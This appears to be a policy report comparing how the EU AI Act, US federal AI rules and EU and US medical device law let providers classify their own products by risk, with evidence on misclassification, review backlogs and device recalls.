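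An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular use. The officer must find in writing that meeting the requirement would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, and must report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget. An agency can avoid all the requirements more easily, without a waiver, by deciding that the AI is not a principal basis for the decision. A small number of waivers could therefore mean that agencies are complying or that they are classifying uses below high-impact. The more revealing entries in agencies' public inventories are the uses that an agency should have presumed to be high-impact but decided were not.

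### The case for questionnaires

Impact assessments go back to US environmental law of 1969. Supporters value them partly because a team that has to write down who could lose from a wrong decision may notice a problem while the design is still easy to change. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) provides some experimental support for this. In the study, 38 university students took on roles such as product manager and worked in teams, each of which completed one of three forms, including Canada's, for an imagined generative AI system. The exercise changed how some students saw the system's risks and the responsibility of AI experts for dealing with them. The students also doubted how well the forms would help anyone foresee or prevent harm. Because they had no product to launch and no reason to want a low score, the study is better evidence about what people learn from the forms than about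 whether they would classify a system honestly.

The stronger argument for a questionnaire is that it leaves a record of answers that can be compared with each other, which a one-line declaration that a system is low-risk would not. The department published its answers about the benefits model, so anyone can see that it answered "no" both when asked whether the model is hard to explain and when asked whether it can produce reasons. Canada's *Open Government Portal* provides assessments as data files as well as documents, so a researcher could search all of them for contradictions.

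The record is useful only if it covers the right subjects and someone reads it. Das and colleagues found that entries in the Canadian register describe technical functions and efficiency but mostly leave out staff training, human discretion and uncertainty about the results. The assessment form has more questions about these subjects, but at Level I no outside expert has to read the answers. Canada could fix much of this cheaply by giving unknown answers a middle score instead of the lowest and by sending a random sample of Level I assessments to a peer reviewer.

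## Self-classification under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a provider determines whether its system is high-risk by answering legal questions about what the system is and what it is for, rather than by calculating a score. No official has to approve the classification before the system goes on sale. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, design it so that people can oversee it, and run a quality management system. Providers of most other systems have few duties or none.

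High-risk classification has no enforcement record because the rules don't apply yet. Most of them were due to start on 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI that the European Parliament and Council signed in July 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for systems whose use is on the Act's high-risk list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay was partly because technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing with updates to October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and have since published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

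The most detailed guide to classification so far is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), dated 19 May. Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* notes that the Commission had missed a February deadline. In September, the Commission's help page for companies, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still called the text a draft, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, writes that the Commission plans to adopt one by the end of 2026. The final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably start from them.

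### AI systems and regulated products

Software counts as an AI system only if it infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A spreadsheet that adds up marks using a recruiter's formula would probably fall outside the Act, even if an employer used it to reject thousands of people. The hiring tool from the earlier examples learned its ranking from data, so it is an AI system.

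An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. This applies when the system is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. The high-risk classification doesn't by itself add an outside assessment. Where the product law lets a manufacturer follow official standards instead of using an outside assessor, the manufacturer keeps that option if it also applies standards that cover the AI Act's requirements.

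The 2026 regulation made the definition of "safety component" depend partly on the purpose that the provider determines. The provider of the factory camera that both protects workers and prevents jams might therefore try to avoid the high-risk class by listing only jam prevention as its purpose. But a component also counts if its failure would endanger health or safety, whatever its stated purpose, so the camera is a safety component if workers rely on it to stop the press. The provider makes this judgement first and might argue that a separate guard would stop the press anyway, but an inspector can check that claim by examining the machine.

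The 2026 regulation took machinery such as the press out of most of the AI Act and required the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Lawmakers also excluded products that need an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

### The list of high-risk uses

A system that isn't part of a regulated product can still be high-risk if its use appears in Annex III of the Act. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. Only certain uses within each area count. For example, the list includes tools that score people's creditworthiness but not tools that score companies from their balance sheets. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add or remove uses under conditions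 the Act sets.

The entry on employment includes tools that place targeted job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. The European Commission reads "evaluate" to cover tools that appreciably influence who gets the job, even if they don't make the decision. A tool that puts some applications ahead of others can therefore count.

This step depends on the system's intended purpose. Under the Act, this purpose is determined from the instructions, advertising, sales material, public statements and technical documentation together, so the provider can't define it in a single document. If the hiring company's manual describes a filing aid but its sales staff demonstrate the ranking, then ranking is part of the intended purpose. Under the draft guidelines, terms of service that forbid high-risk uses likewise don't help a provider whose examples or marketing promote them.

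The draft is stricter still about general-purpose systems. If a chatbot's provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses become part of its intended purpose and the chatbot is high-risk. Providers can avoid this by excluding hiring, credit scoring and the other listed uses in all their materials. Some employers will still use the chatbot to rank applicants, and by changing its purpose they can themselves become providers of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties.

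A small shop that pastes ten applications into a chatbot is unlikely to know that it may have become the provider of a high-risk system. Under the 2026 regulation, the original provider must normally give the new provider technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing. It doesn't have to if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The exclusion that keeps the chatbot out of the high-risk class can therefore leave the shop responsible for a system it cannot assess.

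Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system off the high-risk list, because it doesn't change what the system is for. In the European Commission's draft, a tool that lists the "top 5 candidates" is high-risk even though recruiters can overrule it. Human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk systems, so it would be odd if promising it exempted a system from those duties. Under New York City's hiring law, by contrast, an employer can avoid an audit by treating the software's ranking as one factor among several.

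### The Article 6(3) filter

A provider whose system has a listed use can still declare that it is not high-risk if the system meets at least one of the four conditions in Article 6(3), often called the filter. The filter does not apply to AI that is high-risk because of the product it belongs to. The examples in the table come from the draft guidelines.

| Condition | Meets it | Doesn't meet it |
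|---|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling evidence as "useful" or "less useful" |
| It improves the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed text | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment | Checking anonymised hiring decisions for bias | Inferring criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment |
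| It performs a preparatory task | Giving a benefits official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending a decision on a particular claim |

The third condition allows the system the largest role. A person must finish the original assessment before the system analyzes it. The system can then flag a decision that differs from earlier ones, and someone may change that decision after a proper review. The reviewer has to consider the original evidence as well as the system's output, so clicking "accept" on each alert would not be enough.

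A provider whose system meets one of the filter's conditions doesn't have to estimate harm. The European Commission says that no separate risk assessment takes place, even though some risks may remain. The filter therefore uses a system's task as a proxy for its impact, and the task can be a poor guide. Suppose a document sorter fails to recognise foreign degrees in 2 per cent of 400,000 applications, so that recruiters who search its database for graduates miss 8,000 people. The sorter is not high-risk, but a ranking tool that a small firm uses on 200 applications a year is, even though it can harm at most 200 people a year.

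An authority would have some grounds to challenge the sorter's exemption. The Commission wants the four conditions read narrowly and in light of a general requirement that an exempt system must not materially influence decisions. A provider that knew about the missing degrees would struggle to meet that requirement. But the provider might not know, because its duty to test for such errors depends largely on the system being high-risk.

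Despite the filter, a system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their work performance, reliability or health. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it needn't involve a judgement or prediction about them. The rule also applies when the people profiled aren't the system's obvious subjects. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool looks for departures from a company's past hiring patterns, which the third condition would allow, but the tool is high-risk because it also profiles the recruiters who conduct the interviews by evaluating them.

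### The hiring tool as a sorter and as a ranker

Suppose the hiring company sells two versions of its tool. The sorter reads each application, extracts the applicant's degrees and previous jobs, and files them in a database that recruiters can search. The ranker does the same and then puts the applicants in order of suitability.

| Step | Sorter | Ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system? | Yes | Yes |
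| Is it a regulated product or a safety component of one? | No | No |
| Is its use on the list? | Yes, recruitment | Yes, recruitment |
| Does it meet a filter condition? | Yes, a narrow procedural task | No, it evaluates applicants |
| Does it profile people? | No | Yes |
| Result | Not high-risk, but the company must document and register it | High-risk |

The draft guidelines contain close matches for both versions, so the answers are clear on paper, but the two are hard to keep apart in practice. Suppose a recruiter searches the sorter's database for "Java, five years' experience". If the results list the newest applications first, the tool is still a filing system. A programmer could change it in an afternoon to list the best matches first, and it would then be ranking people.

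The Commission exempts the searchable database of applications, but treats as high-risk a sourcing tool in which recruiters enter criteria such as years of experience and receive a shortlist of matching profiles. A provider could honestly believe that its search tool fits either example. The draft also describes the exempt database as a narrow procedural task while citing the provision on preparatory tasks. The Commission's *AI Act* overview page gives "CV-sorting software" as an example of high-risk AI, but sorting can mean either filing or ranking.

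Dividing the ranker into separately registered modules wouldn't help the company. Under the draft guidelines, the modules count as a single system if together they materially influence decisions about individuals. A module that only extracts facts would be exempt if the company sold it separately as a filing tool, but not if its output feeds the ranker. The Commission applies the same principle to AI agents that carry out linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

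Self-classification works best when one company makes all the parts. If three firms make one module each and an employer connects them, the combined system is clearly high-risk, but it is less clear which firm should have known that it would be. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibility passes along such a chain.

### Registration and checks by authorities

A provider that uses the filter must write down its reasoning before the system goes on sale. According to the draft, the document should describe the system's intended purpose and explain why its use is on the high-risk list, which filter condition applies and why, and why the system doesn't profile anyone. For the sorter, this might take two or three pages. The company keeps the document and shows it to an authority on request.

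The provider must also register the system in an EU database. In its November 2025 omnibus proposal, the Commission wanted to abolish this registration and keep only the internal document. The EU's data protection authorities objected in January 2026 that this would reduce accountability and encourage providers to claim the exemption without good reason. Parliament and Council kept the registration but reduced the information providers must submit. This seems a good compromise, because an authority can learn from even a short entry that the system exists and that its provider claimed an exemption. Without the entry, the authority would have to find the system before it could ask for the document.

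However, registration covers only providers that use the filter. A provider that decides its system doesn't have a listed use doesn't have to write an assessment under Article 6 or register in the database. The hiring company could call the sorter an office filing program, say nothing about recruitment in its materials, and never appear in the database. A provider that wants to escape attention would therefore do better to deny that its system has a listed use than to claim an exemption. The database will probably contain the more careful providers, and an authority that checks only the database will miss most of the evasive ones.

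Under Article 80, the national market surveillance authorities that enforce the Act can evaluate a system if they have sufficient reason to think its provider wrongly used the filter. They can order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements and correct the system. They can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid those requirements. Customers could also check classifications, and the European Commission encourages organisations that buy AI systems to look up exemptions in the database. An employer has some reason to do this because it has duties of its own if the tool is high-risk, but it also benefits from a low classification, which removes those duties.

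The 2026 regulation gave some of this work to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The Office has sole responsibility for supervising most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI inside very large online platforms. If OpenAI sold a hiring assistant based on one of its own models, the Office would supervise it, but a national authority would supervise the same assistant if a start-up built it on that model. A national authority that suspects a violation by a provider the Office supervises can refer the case to the Office, which then has four months to say whether it will act. This arrangement should make decisions about the largest developers consistent, but the Office and national authorities could still disagree about whether two similar hiring tools meet the same filter condition.

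Some systems will avoid classification because of their age. The high-risk duties don't apply to a system already on the market at a cut-off date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The 2026 regulation clarifies that one lawful sale before that date also exempts later copies of the same model. A company could rush to sell one copy of a ranker before the cut-off, then keep selling the same design for years. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

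AI developers update their products often, so the rule's effect will depend heavily on which updates count as significant. Boeing described a powerful new flight-control function as an addition to an existing system, and an AI provider would have a similar reason to describe retraining a model as routine maintenance. A provider that takes the rule seriously might instead delay an update that would make its system safer, because the update could bring the whole system under the high-risk rules.

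### How many systems are high-risk

In 2021 the Commission forecast that 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications would be high-risk. Later studies found higher shares in their samples. In 2023 the German company appliedAI assessed 106 AI systems for use in businesses. It judged 18 per cent to be high-risk and 42 per cent low-risk, and could not classify the remaining 40 per cent, so the true share of high-risk systems in that sample could have been anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent. A company classifying these systems could have reported any share in that range without misstating a fact, depending on how often it resolved doubts in its own favour.

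That study predates the filter. Some of the unclear systems would now qualify for an exemption, although the four conditions are open to interpretation. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's 2026 study of 628 German start-ups used the final rules. It classified 559 of them, 142 (25 per cent) as high-risk. The high-risk share of the full sample lies between 23 and 34 per cent, depending on the 69 start-ups it could not classify.

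These results don't refute the Commission's forecast, because neither sample represents all AI applications. The 2026 figure also counts companies rather than systems, and a start-up with one high-risk product may have several harmless ones. It relies on public descriptions, which are partly advertising and may include a feature that the product lacks or omit the one that determines its risk class. The study is still useful for planning, because if a quarter of AI start-ups do have a high-risk product, authorities will have considerably more work than the forecast implied.

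Marc Hauer and colleagues reached a similar figure in 2023 by a different method. They had experts in law and computer science classify AI systems from a German database under the Commission's original proposal and concluded that the Act would regulate about 30 per cent of them. They also found several provisions too vague to apply with confidence and warned that the database was not representative.

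Schnitzer and colleagues surveyed the 78 practitioners who tried their web tool for classifying AI systems. Of the 67 who answered a question about difficulty, 21 said they had found classification difficult. The study didn't measure whether anyone reached the correct class, so some of the other 46 may have been wrong without noticing. All the practitioners worked for one very large company, where legal advice is easier to get than in a firm of thirty people.

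In 2023, Hilmy Hanif and colleagues measured how accurately people classified AI systems with and without a decision tree that led them through the rules. With the tree, people without legal training were considerably more accurate and took much less time. This suggests that some misclassification comes from confusion, which better guidance could reduce cheaply. The study is weak evidence about providers who would gain from a low classification, since the participants had no product to sell.

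None of these studies shows how often providers deliberately under-classify their systems. Estimating that rate would require a provider's own classification, an independent judgement of the same system, and evidence of why they differ. The studies of AI systems have only the independent judgement, and the studies of people have participants with nothing at stake. Suppose independent reviewers disagreed with providers' real classifications of 60 out of 500 systems. If providers chose the lower class in 30 of those cases and the higher class in 30, confusion would be a good explanation. If they chose the lower class in 55, their incentives would probably have played a part. But that pattern could still come from sincere optimism, as with Boeing's engineers, and only internal documents or testimony could show intent.

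### The dispute over the filter

Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, every system with a listed use would have been high-risk. Lawmakers in both Parliament and the Council thought this was too broad. A program that schedules job interviews, for example, would have been subject to the same requirements as one that decides who gets an interview. Parliament's June 2023 version would have let providers claim that a system posed no significant risk, but they would have had to notify an authority, which would then have had three months to object. The final Act drops this notification requirement and lets providers rely on their own judgement.

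In September 2023, more than 100 civil society organisations asked lawmakers to remove the exemption, arguing that it would let companies with a financial interest decide whether the law's main protections applied to them. The following month, Parliament's legal service also objected that giving developers such broad discretion conflicted with the Act's aim and would create legal uncertainty. Negotiators later made systems that profile people ineligible for the exemption, which addresses part of the criticism. The change excludes many of the tools that worried the critics most, such as those that score job applicants, benefit claimants or suspects.

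Industry groups see the opposite problem, and the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) argued in 2026 for wider exemptions. This is reasonable in some areas. The Commission wants the conditions read narrowly, so a provider with a harmless but slightly unusual tool may face costs out of proportion to any harm it could do. Each such tool in the high-risk class also gives authorities another file to review, when they will be short of staff.

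The critics are more convincing on who should decide, and industry on the need for some exemption. Parliament's 2023 version would have met both concerns, but it would have added a delay of up to three months and sent authorities a steady stream of notifications. If authorities had lacked the staff to read them, most would presumably have gone through without any real check. The current database is less of a burden on providers and creates no delay, but authorities have to spot bad classifications themselves. Wider exemptions would be easier to justify once authorities have compared some real classifications with independent ones, which can't begin before December 2027.

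## Medical device classes in the EU and the United States

Medical device regulators have sorted products by risk for decades, so they have a record of real classifications, which the AI Act lacks. The EU and the United States both call their risk tiers classes. In the EU, manufacturers classify their own products by applying written rules. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigns a class to each type of device, and most products it reviews reach the market because they resemble an earlier one.

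### How each system assigns a class

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation replaced a 1993 directive and has applied since May 2021. It has four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. *Medical Device Apps* (Keutzer and Simonsson, 2020) explains that software becomes a medical device when its manufacturer states a medical purpose for it, such as diagnosis or treatment. The manufacturer then works out the class. For most class I products, it compiles the technical documents, declares that the product meets the law and, without any outside review of the documents, adds the CE mark, which allows sale throughout the EU.

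For devices in class IIa and above, a notified body must inspect the manufacturer's quality system and documents. Notified bodies are independent organisations that national authorities designate to assess products before sale, and each manufacturer chooses which one to hire. Class III devices normally also need a clinical trial. When manufacturers classify their own devices, the boundary between classes I and IIa matters most, because no one may ever notice a device wrongly placed in class I.

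The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. Most class I devices, such as elastic bandages, need no review before sale. Most class II devices go through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier device it has chosen, called a predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions. Class III devices need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device is safe and effective in its own right.

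A device with no predicate goes into class III automatically, even if its risk is low. Its manufacturer can make a "De Novo" request for a lower class. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new device type, and later products can use the original device as their predicate.

### An eye-screening app under both systems

Suppose a company builds an app that examines photographs of the retina. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels there, and patients who are treated late can permanently lose sight. A nurse takes the photographs, and the app reports whether the patient should see an eye specialist.

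In the EU the app is a medical device, because it analyses data about an individual patient for a medical purpose. Its class depends on Rule 11, which the 2017 regulation introduced for software. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health.

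Blindness is irreversible, so a literal reading of the rule puts the app in class III. The company could reply that patients come back for screening every year and one missed result rarely causes blindness, which points to class IIb or even IIa. EU guidance would give this argument some support. Keutzer and Simonsson note that the guidance interprets the rule less strictly than its wording suggests. It puts software that ranks treatment options for a doctor in class IIa, although an error there might kill a patient. That leaves classes IIa, IIb and III open to argument, but not class I, and a notified body will review the company's argument.

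In the United States, the FDA granted a De Novo request in 2018 for IDx-DR, a program that does the same job, and created a class II type for such software. In a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites, IDx-DR correctly identified 87 per cent of those with more than mild disease and 90 per cent of those without it. The new company can cite IDx-DR or one of its successors and submit data showing that its app performs comparably.

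| | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Stated purpose and the harm a wrong decision could do | Device type |
| Who applies it first | Manufacturer | FDA, when it classified the type |
| Class of the eye app | IIa, IIb or III | II |
| Reviewer | Notified body that the manufacturer hires | FDA |
| Basis of the review | Clinical evaluation of the app | Comparison with an earlier device |

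The American developer has less room to argue for a low class, but it has some control over how its app is compared with an existing device. If the app also estimated the patient's risk of a heart attack from the same photograph, it would no longer have the same intended use as IDx-DR. The company might then need a new De Novo request, so it would have a reason to present the new feature as a small extension, much as Boeing did with its flight-control software.

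### Dutch apps without a CE mark

Under the 1993 directive, most stand-alone software was in class I or fell outside device law. The best count comes from the Netherlands, where van Drongelen, de Bruijn and colleagues examined 271 health apps for RIVM, the national public health institute, in *Apps under the medical devices legislation* (2019). They collected the apps between November 2017 and February 2018 and judged from public descriptions that 56 were medical devices. They found no CE mark on 36 of the 56.

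Some of the 36 apps may have been legal. The researchers could not open 13 of them, often because the app cost money or needed a login code, and these may have had a mark inside. Even if all 13 had one, 23 of the 56 devices (41 per cent) would still have had no visible mark. Other apps may have been meant only for countries outside the EU, although Dutch users could download them.

The researchers emailed 16 manufacturers and heard from three. One persuaded them that its heart-rate monitor was not a medical device after all. Another was still applying for the CE mark, although its app was already available. The third had consulted a lawyer and the official decision trees before putting a CE mark on a urology questionnaire that RIVM didn't consider a device. In all, four apps had a mark that RIVM thought they didn't need. Three replies are too few to show how much of the problem was evasion,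 but they suggest that outside experts also make mistakes when they classify an app from its web page.

The rules made some odd distinctions. An app counted as a medical device if it calculated a result with an algorithm, but not if it looked up the result in a digitised table. Preventing a disease counted as a medical purpose but preventing an injury did not, so the law did not cover an app to prevent sunburn. Two of the three decision trees that van Drongelen and colleagues tried would also have excluded an app for photographing possible skin tumours because it only stored the pictures, even though it worked with a lens that was itself a certified medical device.

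### What Rule 11 changed

RIVM also classified the 56 devices under both sets of rules.

| Class | 1993 directive | 2017 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| I | 33 (59%) | 9 (16%) |
| IIa | 16 (29%) | 35 (63%) |
| IIb | 6 (11%) | 10 (18%) |
| III | 1 (2%) | 2 (4%) |

Van Drongelen and colleagues assigned these classes themselves, so the table measures a change in the law, not how often manufacturers broke it. One app predicted which patients with chronic liver disease would die within three months, and doctors used the score to decide who should get a donor organ first. Under the directive it was in class I, so its manufacturer could have declared conformity without any outside check. Rule 11 puts it in class III. An app that helped set the dose of a blood thinner moved from class I to class IIb. The old rules were at fault in cases like these, because a manufacturer could follow them and still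 place its product in a tier far too low for the harm it could do.

Rule 11 may have overcorrected. Van Drongelen and colleagues warn that a strict reading would cover nearly every measuring device, because doctors use measurements to make decisions. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, almost no medical software is in class I under the current wording.

Some manufacturers still use class I. *mHealth application as a class I medical device* (Elunurm, 2023), a master's thesis from Tallinn, examined mobile apps that companies had registered in that class under the new regulation. Most were only for patients, often people with mental or neurological conditions, and the most common medical function was a course of cognitive behavioural therapy. These apps typically claim to alleviate a disease. Rule 11 mostly covers software that informs a decision, so an app that treats depression directly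 can be in class I, while one that helps a doctor choose a treatment is in class IIa.

Elunurm used these registrations to draft advice for other manufacturers on when class I is available. The advice is useful to a company with no other precedent, but no notified body had checked the registrations, and Elunurm says that manufacturers want class I because it is faster and cheaper. If some of them put their devices in too low a class, others who follow their example will repeat the error.

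Competitors can sue to correct such errors. In February 2024, after a rival sued, a Hamburg appeal court ruled that a dermatology app marketed as class I belonged in class IIa or higher. A rival that has paid for a notified body's review knows the product category well and has a strong reason to object, but this kind of enforcement works only where such a rival exists.

A correct class doesn't guarantee a good review. The EU rewrote its device law partly because the French company Poly Implant Prothèse had secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The implants were already in class III, and a notified body had been inspecting the company.

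### The queue at notified bodies

The old directive would have required a notified body for 23 of the 56 Dutch devices, and the new regulation would require one for 47, which roughly doubles the reviewers' workload for the same products. The change was much larger for laboratory tests, which have their own regulation: RIVM found that the share in a higher risk category would rise from 7 to 84 per cent. Notified bodies also had to obtain a new designation and reassess products they had certified under the old law.

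Notified bodies could not keep up with applications under the new device regulation. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission. Lawmakers responded by postponing the deadlines several times. In a resolution, the European Parliament (2024) described the extensions as a way to keep products from leaving the market.

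Under the current timetable, an app that was legally in class I before May 2021 can stay on sale without a certificate until the end of 2028, if its manufacturer applied for one in time and doesn't change the design significantly. Lawmakers adopted Rule 11 in 2017, so some apps will have avoided its main effect for eleven years. A new app has to comply from the start, so older products, which had the lightest review, can stay on sale while newer ones wait for certificates. As with the AI Act's exemption for older systems, companies may also put off improvements to keep the exemption.

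Doctors as well as manufacturers have complained about the new rules. BioMed Alliance (2026), which represents 34 European medical societies, blames them for high costs and a reduced supply of essential devices and tests. Its members use devices more than they sell them, so its statement is better evidence of shortages than similar ones from the trade association MedTech Europe in *Revision proposal is first step towards fixing Europe’s complex Medical Devices* (2025). Some doctors also have a stake in the rules. EANM's *Proposal for a Revision of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026), from the European nuclear medicine association, calls software certification slow and expensive and asks for lighter treatment of devices that hospitals develop in-house. Both medical groups still want to keep strong safety rules.

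The queue had causes other than Rule 11, which covers only software. The regulation also demanded more evidence for devices of every kind. Gemmell (2026), in *MDR and IVDR revision should mean much-needed simplification*, attributes the backlogs to a shortage of notified bodies. With more of them, the same classes would have caused less delay. But lawmakers can rewrite a classification rule faster than anyone can train hundreds of qualified assessors, so they should probably have estimated the number of reviews before they moved the boundary between classes.

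### The proposal to lower some classes

The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (16 December 2025) would amend the device regulation, including Rule 11. *Medical devices*, a European Parliament briefing (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), reports that an evaluation had found unnecessary costs and bottlenecks. According to a UK government memorandum on the proposal, the evaluation also found that the existing rules were achieving their aim of making devices safer.

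According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, a Commission official told a conference that the aim was to match the class of software more closely to its clinical risk and avoid raising it unnecessarily. Lawyers disagree about what the new wording would do. A&O Shearman thinks it could put significantly more software in class I, and Baker McKenzie (2025) points out that those products would no longer need a notified body. But Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* says that almost all medical software would stay in class IIa or above. If specialists can read the draft so differently, so can manufacturers, and those who would save the most from the class I reading have a reason to adopt it.

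The proposal would also generally remove the time limit on certificates, which now last at most five years, and have notified bodies carry out periodic reviews in proportion to risk. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a July 2026 statement by the German association of testing companies, objects that the plan would largely abolish unannounced audits. Some of the association's members earn fees as notified bodies, so it has a financial interest in more checks. Even so, the implant scandal is a reason to take the objection seriously, because that company hid its industrial silicone from inspectors whose visits it expected.

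The European Parliament's public health committee voted on the proposal on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On the same day, TÜV-Verband criticised the reduction in independent checks and the plan to exempt medical devices from parts of the AI Act. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text, so the 2017 version of Rule 11 applies for now.

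### Approval by similarity in the United States

A different weakness of the American system is that the 510(k) route establishes only that a device resembles an earlier one, called a predicate. Many of the original predicates were on the market before Congress passed the device law of 1976, and nobody had systematically assessed them. In 2011 an Institute of Medicine committee, which reviewed the route at the FDA's request, concluded that it was not designed to determine whether a device is safe and effective. The committee stressed that it was not calling the devices on the market unsafe, but it recommended replacing the 510(k) route, which the FDA declined to abolish.

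Small differences can accumulate along a chain of comparisons. Suppose the FDA accepts an eye app that finds two percentage points fewer cases than its predicate, because the gap is within the study's margin of error. If this happens five times in a row, starting from IDx-DR, the fifth app finds 77 per cent of cases, compared with 87 per cent for IDx-DR. Each comparison was reasonable, but the FDA would not have accepted the fifth app if it had been compared directly with IDx-DR.

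In 2013 Ardaugh and colleagues traced the ancestry of one metal-on-metal hip implant in the New England Journal of Medicine and found 95 earlier devices, going back more than five decades. The FDA had cleared the implant without a clinical trial. Its manufacturer, DePuy, recalled it in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide.

A predicate may also be faulty. In 2023 Kadakia and colleagues reported in JAMA on 156 devices cleared through the 510(k) route that had the most serious kind of recall between 2017 and 2021. They identified predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of these (44 per cent) had relied on a predicate that also had such a recall. Devices with a recalled predicate were about 6.4 times as likely to have a serious recall themselves as matched devices without one.

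This is fairly strong evidence that a device's predicate helps predict its risk, because every device in the comparison had taken the same route. It is weaker evidence that the fault passed from one device to the next. Infusion pumps usually have other infusion pumps as predicates, and pumps may just be dangerous devices. Either way, regulators could look harder at any application that cites a recalled device. In September 2023, the FDA published draft advice to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls.

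### Why a recall doesn't prove a wrong class

A recall is a correction or withdrawal of a faulty product, and for software it may be just an update. Critics of the 510(k) route often cite a 2011 study in which Zuckerman and colleagues examined 113 of the most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009. Eighty of the devices had come through 510(k) and 21 through premarket approval. Far more devices go through 510(k) than through premarket approval, so these counts alone don't show that a 510(k) device is more likely to be recalled.

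Dubin and colleagues compared recall rates instead of counts in JAMA Network Open in 2021. They followed 310 devices with premarket approval and 28,246 that the FDA had cleared through 510(k) between 2008 and 2017. Companies recalled about 27 per cent of the approved devices and about 11 per cent of the cleared ones. After adjusting for time on the market, devices with premarket approval were 2.7 times as likely to have a recall and about seven times as likely to have one of the most serious kind.

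Nobody concludes from this that stricter review makes devices more dangerous. The FDA reserves premarket approval mainly for products such as pacemakers, which can kill when they fail. The recall rate depends on how many devices are faulty when they reach the market and on how many of those faults someone finds and acts on:

recall rate = P(fault at release) × P(recall, given a fault)

The probability of a fault at release depends on the difficulty of the product and the quality of the review. Suppose that 30 per cent of high-class devices start with a serious fault and review removes half of these faults, leaving 15 per cent of devices with one. Hospitals watch these devices closely, so nine in ten of the remaining faults lead to a recall. Among low-class devices, 15 per cent have a fault, nobody reviews them, and only three in ten faults lead to a recall. The recall rates are therefore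 13.5 per cent for the high class and 4.5 per cent for the low class. Assigning reviewers by recall rate would wrongly favour the high class, where only 1.5 per cent of devices still have an unresolved fault, compared with 10.5 per cent in the low class.

To show that a device's class was too low, an investigator would need to know what went wrong and whether the review required for the next class up would have caught it. If a diagnostic program misses disease in patients unlike those in its test data, that is evidence that the class was too low, because a clinical trial could have revealed the problem. A battery failure caused by a supplier's bad batch is much weaker evidence, because it has little to do with the design review.

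### Recalls of AI devices

By mid-2025 the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had about 1,250 entries, nearly all of which had come through 510(k). A 2025 study by Lee and colleagues in JAMA Health Forum examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them (6 per cent) accounted for 182 recalls. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation, which means testing on patients or their data.

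The AI devices' recall rate of 6 per cent is lower than the 11 per cent that Dubin and colleagues found for 510(k) devices generally, but the AI devices were mostly newer and had less time to fail. A group of new devices will also always seem to fail early, because any recall of a device that has been on sale for eight months must have happened within those eight months. A fair comparison would follow AI devices and similar devices without AI for the same period after release.

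The link with missing validation is more useful because it suggests a specific requirement that a regulator could add, but it is only an association. Publicly traded companies made about half of the AI devices in the study but accounted for more than nine in ten of the recalls. They may have skipped validation because of pressure from investors, as some of the researchers suggest, or their products may be in more hospitals, where more people can notice a fault. Dividing recalls by the number of patients examined would help separate these explanations, but companies rarely publish that number.

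### Software that avoids the device rules

Both systems leave general wellness software outside device law. Van Drongelen and colleagues did not count a sports app that only measures heart rate as a medical device, and US law has excluded many such products since 2016. As under the AI Act, a company may therefore gain more by arguing that its product is not covered than by arguing that it belongs in a lower class.

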